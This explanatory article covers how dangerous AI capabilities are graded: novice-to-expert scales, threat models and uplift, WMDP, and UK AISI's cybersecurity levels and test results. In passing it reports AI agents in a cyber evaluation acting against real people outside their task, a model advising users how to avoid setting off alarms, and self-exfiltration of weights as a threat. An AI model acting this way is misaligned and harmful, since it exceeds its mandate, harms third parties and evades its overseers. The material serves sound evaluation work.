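# Graded Levels of Domain Knowledge, Agency and Reasoning in Assessing Dangerous AI Capabilities

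## What a capability level is and why assessors use one

A capability level is a grade on an ordered scale, based on how difficult a task an AI model can do in a given field. Most scales run from novice to expert, and some extend beyond human ability. Assessors use them mainly in fields where skill can cause large-scale harm, such as cybersecurity, virology and chemistry. A model at "expert" level in network security can do work that a person would need many years of practice to do. Companies and governments want these grades because they must decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards, and they cannot settle those questions from test scores alone.

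Assessors look for dangerous capabilities, and many impressive skills do not qualify. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a skill becomes dangerous when it loosens a constraint between a particular person or group and a harm they could plausibly cause. A model that explains uranium enrichment very well may not meet this definition, because the reader still lacks centrifuges. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues separated tests for dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Capability levels come from tests of ability, so they do not measure inclination. The dangerous capabilities in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also include abilities that would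 help a model escape human oversight, such as copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a new server.

### Who tests, and how

The companies that build frontier models test them, usually before release, and so do government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set up by the British government in 2023, had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Companies also rely on outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that these evaluators often have little time and limited access to the model and information about it, so two assessors who give the same grade may have tested with very different thoroughness. Testing also carries risks. AISI paused its riskiest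 cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took action against real people, outside the task they had been given. In October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that most evaluation work could resume.

The methods differ a good deal in cost and in what they can show:

- Question sets test knowledge and specific skills, and software does the marking. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each hold more than 280 open-ended questions.
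- Long-form tasks ask for a complete piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol. AISI marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that the protocol lacks something without which the experiment would fail.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and leave it to work through many steps in a simulated setting. One such setting is a cyber range, a mock computer network that it can attack safely.
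- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model, probing its abilities and trying to get past its safeguards.
- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with a control group who have only the internet.

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described automated tests as potentially "broad but shallow", giving a first indication of capability and helping experts decide where to investigate further. AISI has also written that "there is no one test which is the test" and that its results are not safety certificates.

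### What a bare score leaves out

Suppose a model scores 50 percent on AISI's biology questions. That beats people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who averaged 38 percent on the same questions, though it would look like a poor mark at school. Their average is a human baseline, the score that people of stated training reach on the same test. In 2025 the best models beat the biology baseline by about 60 percent, an absolute score of roughly 61 percent. Comparing a model's score with the baseline tells an assessor whether the model outscores trained biologists on written questions, but not whether anybody could do harm with it.

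Even a perfect score can leave that open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, although its builders had planted no way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The result is alarming, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists serious caveats from AISI's technical report. The evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The goal was narrow (recovering one administrator's password hash), and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber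 Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned, in remarks carried by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

The score doesn't show who would do what. Assessors describe this in a threat model, a worked-out account of who could cause which harm and by which steps. They call the person or group who might misuse a model the threat actor. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, requires a threat model to define "dangerous capability" at all. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a scheme from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that also considers a model's abilities together with who might misuse them and under what conditions.

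*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes for describing a threat actor: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes matter because the same model gives different actors different amounts of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. CSIS pictures uplift as a ladder leaning towards a gate, where the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and may need only the few that a model can supply, while a novice may gain more rungs from the same model and still end up well short of the gate.

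### Four things called a "level"

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "level", which assessors, companies and journalists use to mean any of four things.

A task difficulty level describes a test item. AISI, for example, sorts its cyber tasks by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them, from technical non-expert to expert. The level is set before any model attempts the task.

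A capability level describes a model, and an assessor infers it from which tasks the model completes and how often. The success rate is easy to overlook. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks. The best models of that period completed apprentice-level tasks, two grades lower, about half the time. Calling such a model "expert-level" applies the grade of the hardest task it ever solved to the model itself.

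Company safety policies also depend heavily on the expertise of the person using the model, but they mostly describe it loosely. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Magic, a coding-model company, is unusually concrete about cyberattacks, describing someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and a million dollars of computing. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" in cyberattacks without saying what that person can do. OpenAI's "novice" in biology and chemistry is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the public. Zhang found no explicit description from Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia for cyberattacks or for biology and chemistry. His survey is student work, but it quotes the policies' wording, so readers can check it against the originals.

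The last sense is the risk category that triggers safeguards, for which the usual term is capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines thresholds as reference levels at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", whose definitions appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), are of this kind: a capability is High if it significantly widens existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it opens a new one. These are judgements about consequences, and they require a threat model as well as test results. (Charnock and colleagues add a stray fifth use, three "access levels" for how much an outside evaluator gets to see. Those have no bearing on how capable the model is.)

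Virology shows why assessors should distinguish the difficulty of a question, the ability of a model and the ability of its user. By 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested outscored human experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Those scores measure how well the models answer difficult questions. Assessors would need separate evidence to conclude that anyone with a subscription now has an expert's ability in the laboratory.

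The evidence is mixed, and none of it supports the claim that a model with expert-level answers makes its user an expert. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9). That is a large effect, but it does not mean 4.7 times the probability. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 percent of the model group would have. This was also a writing task. In a trial that CSIS cites alongside it, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-step procedure. A null result in a trial of that size does not rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may do better. AISI also reports, without giving figures, that novices in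 its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more succeeded more often, though they may also have been more diligent.

### Ordinal scales

Nearly all of these scales are ordinal, meaning they only rank the levels. Level 4 is above level 3, and level 3 is above level 2, but nobody knows whether the two steps are the same size. AISI's cyber grades cover unequal ranges of professional experience: one to three years for an apprentice, three to ten for a practitioner, and ten or more for an expert. Even equal ranges would do little to make the steps equal, since a person may learn far less in their fifth year in a trade than in their first.

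The distance between steps means even less when the steps exist only as descriptions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers assessors nine-step scales of this sort. On its scale for how rich a picture of the world a system has, a system at step 3 accurately predicts the direct consequences of its own outputs. At step 6 it models the likely behaviour of other intelligent agents, and at step 8 it reaches "transcendent or alternate planes of existence". It is not clear what observation would place a system at step 8, let alone how to measure the distance between steps 6 and 8.

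The numbers assigned to capability levels show only their order, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose that, on a four-level scale, model A is at level 2 in biology and level 4 in cybersecurity, while model B is at level 3 in both. Both average 3. Any other rising sequence of numbers would carry the same information, but the averages could differ. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 8 and 9, A would average 5.5 and B would average 8. If they were numbered 1, 2, 3 and 10, A would average 6 and B would average 3. The ranking flips although neither model has changed. For the same reason, a two-level difference cannot mean that one model is twice as dangerous as the other.

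An ordinal scale supports statements such as "at least level 3". Capability thresholds need statements of this form, which is probably the best argument for using levels. If a rule triggers safeguards at a named point, assessors only have to tell which side of that point a model is on. To answer questions about speed or size, they need scales with units. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks in the time a human expert would take, so its finding that this length doubled roughly every eight months is meaningful. Wisakanto and colleagues do something similar for harm, with severity levels that start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000 and 3.5 million deaths. The steps between these levels are very unequal, but readers can see by how much because each level is defined by a number of deaths.

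### Domain knowledge, agency and reasoning

Assessors also have to specify what a level measures, which here is domain knowledge, agency or reasoning. Domain knowledge is what a model knows about a particular field, such as which proteins a virus needs or how a company network checks passwords. Agency is the ability to complete a multi-step task using tools, with little human help. Reasoning is the ability to work out an answer or a plan that cannot be looked up.

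Wisakanto and colleagues grade domain knowledge, agency and reasoning separately, then consider their combined effect. They argue that strong logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a computer system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible if any one were missing. This example is an argument, not an experimental finding, and privileged access is something people grant to a model. It still shows why a single overall grade could mislead.

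AISI found that in 2025 models were beating PhD holders on written biology questions and could find the right DNA sequences in online databases. But they still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, for example because they failed to join the pieces in the right order. A single grade for "biology" would have hidden the gap between what the models knew and what they could complete.

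Agency also changes how much the user's expertise matters. Someone who gets an expert answer about virus recovery still has to do the lab work, and the answer does not give them the skill to do it. In the Zero Energy test, the models received an objective and did everything else themselves, so a user would not have needed to become an expert.

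## Domain knowledge, from novice to expert

Uplift depends partly on what a person already knows, so assessors have to grade people as well as models. The boundary between "novice" and "expert" is hard to define. Scholars who study learning draw the boundaries between levels in different places from scholars who study weapons programmes, and the same person can rank at the top of one scale and halfway up another.

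### The Dreyfus ladder

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus (2004) summarised a model he developed with his brother, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Its stages are novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert, and he illustrated them with people learning to drive and to play chess.

A novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. The rule soon fails, because a driver who changes up too early on a hill will stall. An advanced beginner has driven enough to recognise things that no rule defines, such as the sound of a straining engine. They can therefore use looser advice like "change down when the engine strains", which someone who had never heard that sound could not follow.

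More experience makes a task harder for a while, because the learner now notices more than they can attend to. Competent performers cope by choosing a plan and ignoring whatever is irrelevant to it. A competent driver leaving a motorway on a bend considers speed and road surface, ignores the gears, and decides whether to brake. No manual covers every bend, so the choice may be wrong, and the driver feels responsible for it.

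A proficient driver on a wet bend feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do about it. An expert eases off the accelerator without deliberating. Dreyfus attributes the difference to experience of a vast number of situations, distinguished finely enough that each prompts its own response.

These levels differ in how a person sees a situation and decides what to do. That is hard to judge because an assessor usually sees only the finished work. If a proficient biologist and an expert one both produce a sound protocol, the assessor can't tell from it which of them had to stop and think.

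The evidence is also rather thin. Dreyfus describes a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that strong players can play well without much conscious calculation. But he was only one player, and laboratory work often lacks the complete view of the situation and quick feedback that chess provides.

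Later versions change the number of stages or the criteria for them. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated performers. Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in England, uses a summary that relies more on supervision and standards of work. Its novice needs supervision, its advanced beginner can do simpler tasks alone, and its competent worker reaches an acceptable standard independently. Assessors would do better to start from this version, because a supervisor can check those things without knowing how the person thinks.

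### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The higher levels depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard or impossible to write down in full. The sociologist Harry Collins, in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided it into three kinds, which Zhang calls weak, somatic and communal.

Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that somebody could write down but hasn't. For example, a technician may always warm a flask before using it but never think to mention this in the protocol. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, Olvera gives the muscle memory and sense memory used in delicate laboratory procedures as examples, and says that people learn them through hands-on mentorship. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Each member of an experienced team knows only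 part of how the work gets done, and newcomers pick up this knowledge by working there.

A person can learn weak tacit knowledge from a good explanation, but they need to practice to gain somatic knowledge and to work with colleagues to gain communal knowledge.

### What counts as an expert in weapons work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that collecting the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. According to Zhang, her 2014 book of the same name distinguishes three groups. Novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and expertise in a discipline but have never worked on developing a weapon. Experts have both the theory and the practical experience.

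The bar for "expert" is very high here. Dreyfus would rate a virologist with thirty years of lab experience an expert, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rate the same person a sub-expert. Both ratings are correct because Dreyfus is grading skill at virology and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is grading skill at making weapons. An assessor who reports that a model gives "expert-level" help should therefore say which skill the expert has.

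*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It sorts hazardous knowledge into three layers. The outer layer is general knowledge of the field, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle layer is expert knowledge of a discipline, such as reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence) in virology or reverse engineering in computer security. The innermost layer is knowledge specific to weapons, such as a recipe for smallpox or the means to attack a power grid.

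WMDP tests only the middle layer. Li and colleagues wanted a public benchmark, but public questions about the central layer could have helped attackers. They instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, describes subsets that total 3,668. Scores from different years may therefore not be based on the same questions.

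A low score is more informative than a high one. According to Li and colleagues, a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires. A low score is less reassuring if the model can search the web, since it could look up what it doesn't know.

The layers also rank knowledge by hazard, not depth. Someone can know only a little about reverse genetics, or know general biology very well. WMDP cannot be used to place anyone on the Dreyfus ladder, because a person can pick the right answer from four options either by reasoning slowly or by seeing it immediately.

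### Zhang's five tiers

Zhang draws on all of this work for "prior domain knowledge", one of the six attributes he uses to describe threat actors. He divides it into five tiers, each described by explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, and tacit knowledge. The first two columns below give his tiers and short definitions, and the other two state what those definitions imply.

| Tier | Definition | Explicit knowledge implied | Tacit knowledge implied |
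|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Lacks knowledge relevant to the field | None of use | None of use |
| Aware | Knows concepts and can follow protocols | Basic terms and ideas | Little on paper, but some hand skill if the protocol is for a laboratory |
| Educated | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Enough of a specialism to compare methods | Some sense of which plans are practical |
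| Skilled | Carries out work and fixes problems independently | How the methods work and why they fail | Hand skill and judgement from repeated practice |
| Authoritative | Has intuitive mastery and is highly innovative | Command of the field, including its open problems | Deep practical intuition, probably gained among other specialists |

The most important boundary is between Educated and Skilled. A person could become Educated mostly by reading, but a Skilled person has to make things work and recognise what has gone wrong, which takes practice. The boundary below it, between Aware and Educated, separates people who can use somebody else's plan from those who can make one.

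The phrase "can follow protocols" is the weakest part of the definitions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book that scientific documents contain only a small part of the knowledge behind an experiment, and that even experts can fail to repeat one from the written account. If she is right, following a difficult protocol in the lab takes far more than awareness of the concepts. Zhang could fix this by saying whether he means routine protocols or difficult ones.

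He also derived these tiers from theory, whereas for money and time he used records of real attacks. Nobody has shown that two assessors who read the same description of a person would choose the same knowledge tier.

The tiers describe the human actor, "independent of what AI can provide". If an Aware person completes a Skilled person's task with a model's help, that person is still Aware, and the added ability is uplift. Calling the model "Skilled" would confuse the person's starting level with the help the model gives.

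Zhang uses an actor's starting point to decide what evaluators should test. One of his invented actors is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training, working alone with access to a university laboratory. Explaining microbiology to this person would add little, so Zhang suggests planning tasks, with doctoral or postdoctoral researchers as test subjects. Another is a criminal group of five with good tools but little knowledge of its targets. For this group, he would test whether the model supplies the missing knowledge. He also proposes giving a model hints on steps the actor could manage alone, because it might otherwise fail at one of them and never reach the step where its help would matter.

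### People who fall between the rungs

Suppose someone has read everything about growing viruses but has never worked in a laboratory. They might get nearly full marks on WMDP's biology questions. Zhang would probably call them Educated, because they can plan an approach. Dreyfus would call them a novice, because they know rules and facts but have never had to cope with a real situation. It is unclear how Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's categories would classify them, because it is unclear whether book learning alone counts as expertise in a discipline.

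An experienced technician who knows little theory presents the opposite problem. The technician can run a procedure and fix it when it goes wrong, which makes them Skilled, but may be unable to design an approach, the ability that defines the tier below. A single scale works only if explicit and tacit knowledge rise together. They often do, because universities teach both, but the threat actors who worry assessors most may not have learned that way. It would be safer to record two grades, one for what a person can explain and one for what they can do.

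The two grades should also include a date. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book notes that tacit knowledge decays without practice, while written knowledge lasts. A scientist who stopped doing lab work fifteen years ago may still explain a method well but no longer be able to carry it out.

Experts from neighbouring fields are harder to place. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, reports in its summary of her work that even a thorough understanding of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into weapons expertise. Her book adds that skill with one microorganism does not necessarily carry over to another. Dreyfus would expect this, since he accepts that experts go back to calculating in unfamiliar situations.

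But such a person is hardly a beginner. They know how to run controls and can tell when a result looks wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a study that recruits only novices could underestimate how much a model helps people with intermediate knowledge.

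Assessors disagree on where to place Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's sub-experts. Microsoft's policy, as Zhang quotes it, describes an expert as having "PhD level education in related fields", so many of them would qualify. Zhang places a microbiologist only in the middle tier, Educated, although someone with graduate training can presumably run ordinary experiments alone. That grade makes sense if the domain is the harmful task, but much less if it is microbiology. Assessors therefore need to state the domain this narrowly whenever they grade domain knowledge.

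### Does the ladder fit a model at all?

Models can succeed at a higher level of knowledge while failing at a lower one, which people seldom do. AISI, for example, found models that beat PhD holders on written questions but then botched a plasmid. A person who answers doctoral questions about virology has usually spent years in a laboratory, so an examiner can assume many simpler skills without testing them. A model has no such history and learned largely from text, so its success on a hard question doesn't guarantee success on an easier one.

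A threat model concerns what someone can get done, so an assessor shouldn't care whether an AI model gained its skill the way people do. Dreyfus held that proficiency develops only through bodily, emotionally involved experience, and he compared the novice to a computer following a program. On that view, a model could by definition never be more than competent, however good its work was. Dreyfus may be right about how people become experts, but chess programs beat the best grandmasters without any emotional involvement in the game.

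The better reply is to keep the novice-to-expert scale but use it to grade tasks, as AISI does in cybersecurity, and to report a success rate for each level and kind of task. Assessors then have to test the lower levels too, instead of assuming that the model succeeds at them. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information acquisition, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. The results show a model's strengths and weaknesses. A scale of human expertise is still the right one for these results because a human user has to make up for the weaknesses, and the level of a task shows how much skill that takes.

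This answers most of the objection, but the gaps in a model's knowledge are hard to predict, and users can't fill gaps they don't notice. A trained biologist may spot a wrong step that a novice would carry out. So a model with uneven abilities may be most useful to people who already know a good deal, and a high average score could hide that.

Profiles also go out of date. On ABC-Bench, a newer set of biology tasks that Chan and colleagues describe, every model-driven agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments. Models had failed at similar work in the British tests.

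### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

If the higher levels of expertise require know-how that no text contains, a model trained on text might not be able to bring a user to those levels. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the best-known case for this view. She thinks analysts wrongly base their understanding of biological weapons on nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. In biology, the materials are easier to obtain and the obstacle is knowledge.

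Her book supports the argument with two historical cases. The Soviet programme lasted sixty years and cost an estimated 35 billion dollars, yet its work on engineered pathogens never got beyond an exploratory phase. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about 10 million dollars on anthrax and botulinum weapons and failed at every stage. She does not expect machines to remove the problem, because they seldom automate a whole task and their users need skill to notice and correct errors.

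*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies a similar argument to AI. It argues that assessments of the threat give too much weight to explicit knowledge and too little to tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of development.

The history is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself attributes the failures partly to management, politics and secrecy, which keeps people from talking to each other. A programme that falls short of its goals may also still be able to kill a great many people, and Soviet scientists did turn several known agents into working weapons. None of these programmes had anything like a current AI model.

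Revill and Jefferson (2014) make arguments useful to both camps in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*. They complain that discussions of weapons programmes often push tacit knowledge to the margins, but they also argue, writing before chatbots, that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of it. *Bioweapons proliferation* argues that existing concepts of tacit knowledge are inadequate for assessing the threat or designing policies against it.

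Critics think the barrier is overstated. Chan and colleagues review an analysis which contends that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't mean a novice could complete the work, however, and in the 153-person laboratory trial the help led to only modest gains on intermediate steps. The review also describes how junior researchers used CRISPR-GPT, a system built on a language model, to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Because they were already researchers, the result is better evidence about people with intermediate knowledge than about novices.

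The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge looks like the least durable barrier. The troubleshooting questions on which models outscore virologists have written answers, so they test know-how that someone has put into words.

For somatic knowledge, the threat may come more from robots than from explanations. Chan and colleagues report that BioMARS, which combines AI models with a two-armed robot, grew cells and moved them to fresh dishes about as well as people do by hand. Scripts written by one OpenAI model also directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. These are well-defined tasks on equipment that somebody had to buy, install and maintain. For now, the barrier has therefore moved from manual skill to laboratory access, which is hard for a lone novice to get but fairly easy for an insider at a well-equipped institute.

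Communal knowledge is the hardest to judge. One model can answer questions from several disciplines, so a lone actor might need to recruit fewer specialists. But a team also divides the labour, catches its members' mistakes and remembers what has failed before. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to remain constrained by expertise and physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills and put better information to use. Organised groups of sub-experts therefore deserve at least as much attention as lone novices, but few human trials have tested them so far.

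## Levels of cybersecurity skill, from non-expert to state actor

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grades cybersecurity skill from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. It published the scale in late 2024 in two joint reports with the American institute then known as US AISI. US AISI (2024) gives results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) for OpenAI's o1. Both reports use the same definitions.

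| Level | Whose skill it describes | Published example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone with no cybersecurity skill in the area concerned | None |
| 1, technical non-expert | Someone who knows little or nothing about security but has technical expertise, such as a software engineer | Forge a certificate that makes a server appear to be at a safe web address |
| 2, apprentice | A professional with one to three years in security | Corrupt a network's address records so that victims reach a machine the attacker has chosen |
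| 3, practitioner | A professional with three to ten years in security | "My Place": gain administrator privileges by exploiting three flaws (rated practitioner to expert) |
| 4, expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas of security | "My Place" again |
| 5, moderately resourced state | No further definition | None |
| 6, well-resourced state | No further definition | None |

Most people couldn't pass Level 1, the "non-expert" level. One of its tasks is to work out what a deliberately obscured program does from its assembly code, a low-level programming language. A software engineer with no security training might manage this with some effort. A model that passes Level 1 can therefore do things that most of its users can't.

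### How a task gets its level

The person who writes or adapts a task for UK AISI suggests how skilled an attacker would have to be to solve it. A researcher at the institute then adjusts the suggestions to make them consistent across the set of tasks.

In 2024 the set contained 47 capture-the-flag tasks, which are staged security puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. Fifteen came from a student competition, so reviewers could see how human contestants had done. The levels of the other 32 are based on expert opinion, and US AISI acknowledges that the reviewers did not grade difficulty blind.

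A task's level also depends on how much the prompt reveals. UK AISI usually tells the model little more than where the hidden text is, because a hint about the flaw would make the task easier. The institute shortened the instructions for the model where human contestants may have received fuller ones.

Testers also gave hints to find out how much help a model needed. On My Place, the upgraded Claude consistently found two of the three flaws, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which involved cryptography. On an apprentice-level task, it failed to write a working attack even after testers gave it the correct strategy and the skeleton of the code. A human novice would have gained little from Claude on either task, because it got stuck where the novice would have needed an expert.

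### Moving boundaries

The joint reports define an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. The glossary in AISI's trends report, published a year later, uses the same range and includes less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals in this group. But the report's list of milestones puts apprentice-level work at less than one year of experience. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from July 2026, again uses roughly one to three years, so the lower figure was probably a mistake.

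The slip makes progress look faster than it was. Models advanced from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. If apprentice level is described as under one year of experience instead of one to three, the jump to more than ten years sounds much bigger, although the tasks and scores are the same.

The definitions of the higher levels have also changed. An expert now needs at least ten years of experience, whereas the definition in the joint reports was only that an expert be a veteran. A practitioner can now be a technical expert who specialises in one area, such as a ransomware developer. Taken literally, this definition ranks the world's best codebreaker below a good generalist. That ranking makes sense for people who have to run a whole attack, but much less sense for puzzles that may test a single skill.

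Changes to the tasks can distort comparisons more. In the first joint report, Claude solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36 percent). In the second, the same model solved six of 13 (46 percent). One more success and one fewer task raised its score by ten points. The full set still held 47 tasks, so UK AISI had probably moved one to another level or replaced it.

UK AISI now guards against this by comparing old and new models on the same 70 tasks from a full set of 96. The 70 are made up of 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks.

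### Grading by the clock

Cybench, a public benchmark from researchers at Stanford University, consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. It grades difficulty by first solve time rather than by anyone's judgment. First solve time is how long the first human team took to solve the task during the competition, and it ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

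US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at every task. It solved all 12 tasks that the fastest team had finished within 20 minutes, and six of the 12 that had taken between 29 and 75 minutes. It solved none of the 16 that had taken longer. First solve time therefore predicted o1's success fairly well, at least at the extremes.

First solve time was a much less reliable guide to difficulty in the middle of the range. On all ten attempts, o1 solved a cryptography task with a first solve time of 42 minutes, but it never solved another that had taken the fastest team only 29 minutes. US AISI and UK AISI point out that teams differed in size and that one of the competitions recorded times only for its top eight teams. The clock also runs from the start of the competition, so a task that every team left until last would look harder than it was.

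First solve time has two advantages over the 0 to 6 scale. It comes from something people did, and it has a unit. But it doesn't measure how much skill the task requires. A very good team might need only ten minutes for a puzzle that would defeat anyone with less than ten years of experience. An assessor with a particular attacker in mind, such as a criminal with two years' practice, would learn more from UK AISI's levels.

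Another weakness of Cybench is that its tasks are public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. UK AISI wrote its 32 private tasks partly to avoid this. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, as one would expect if it had seen some of the public answers, but the two sets also differed in difficulty and were too small to show whether it had.

Levels and times work better together than apart, and UK AISI now uses both.

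### Nine kinds of skill

UK AISI grades nine kinds of cybersecurity skill separately, and a task can have a different level in each. The task "Chroot Jail", in which the model must break out of a restricted part of a computer system, is level 2 for exploiting vulnerabilities and for handling operating systems, but level 1 for network operations. The nine kinds also include finding vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving access, writing malicious code, knowledge of critical infrastructure, and planning and executing attacks.

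This is an improvement on a single grade, but failures are hard to interpret. A model that fails Chroot Jail may know plenty about networks but be unable to exploit the flaw, and the failure still lowers its network score. UK AISI acknowledges the problem and includes some tasks that test only one skill.

Claude's results in 2024 were uneven. It solved about a third of the apprentice-level tasks overall and half of those that involved operating systems. But it solved none of the four network tasks above non-expert level, and none of the eight planning and execution tasks at apprentice level or above. On one network task it found every device and, once it understood the task, drew up a correct plan, but it could not carry out the plan even with a tester's help. The number of tasks was very small, but the results suggest that calling the model as a whole "apprentice-level" would have overstated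 its skill.

### Capabilities and domains

*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from the testing company Irregular, divides up the field more cleanly. Irregular helped build UK AISI's advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Irregular defines a capability as the ability to apply cybersecurity knowledge to achieve a goal, and a domain as the setting in which someone applies it.

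Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target. Attackers do it before an attack, by searching public sources for employees' names and the security products a company uses, and again once they are inside the network, by reading configuration files and recorded traffic. The two tasks have similar goals but involve very different work, and being good at one doesn't make someone good at the other.

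UK AISI calls all nine of its kinds of skill "domains", which mixes capabilities with domains. Finding vulnerabilities is a capability in Irregular's sense, because an attacker can do it in a website, a phone or a factory's control system, while critical infrastructure is a domain in which an attacker might use many capabilities. A model that finds flaws in websites at practitioner level may do much worse with industrial machinery, so a level for "finding vulnerabilities" applies only to the settings tested.

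A complete assessment would therefore need a grade for every combination of capability and domain. Irregular lists five main capabilities and, as examples, four domains, which makes 20 combinations. With four levels of difficulty, an assessor would need at least 80 tasks to test each combination once at each level. UK AISI's full set of 96 tasks exceeds that minimum, but a single task at each level would show very little, and Irregular's lists of domains and lesser capabilities are not exhaustive.

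The two schemes also differ on what counts as a cybersecurity skill. Irregular leaves out general programming and planning because they are not unique to the field, although it says poor planning often holds models back. UK AISI includes the planning and execution of attacks, so its grades partly measure agency. An assessor who wants to grade agency separately would find Irregular's scheme easier to use.

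Conversely, Irregular's main capabilities include operational security, or staying hidden during and after an attack, which is not among UK AISI's nine kinds of skill. UK AISI did find that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could warn users when a technique might set off an alarm and advise them how to avoid it. But without a level for stealth, a model could reach "expert" in all nine and still be detected within minutes.

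### States are organisations

Levels 1 to 4 describe individuals, who differ mainly in experience, while levels 5 and 6 describe organisations. An expert cannot reach a state's level through practice alone, because a state also has staff, money and time, as well as access that private individuals cannot get.

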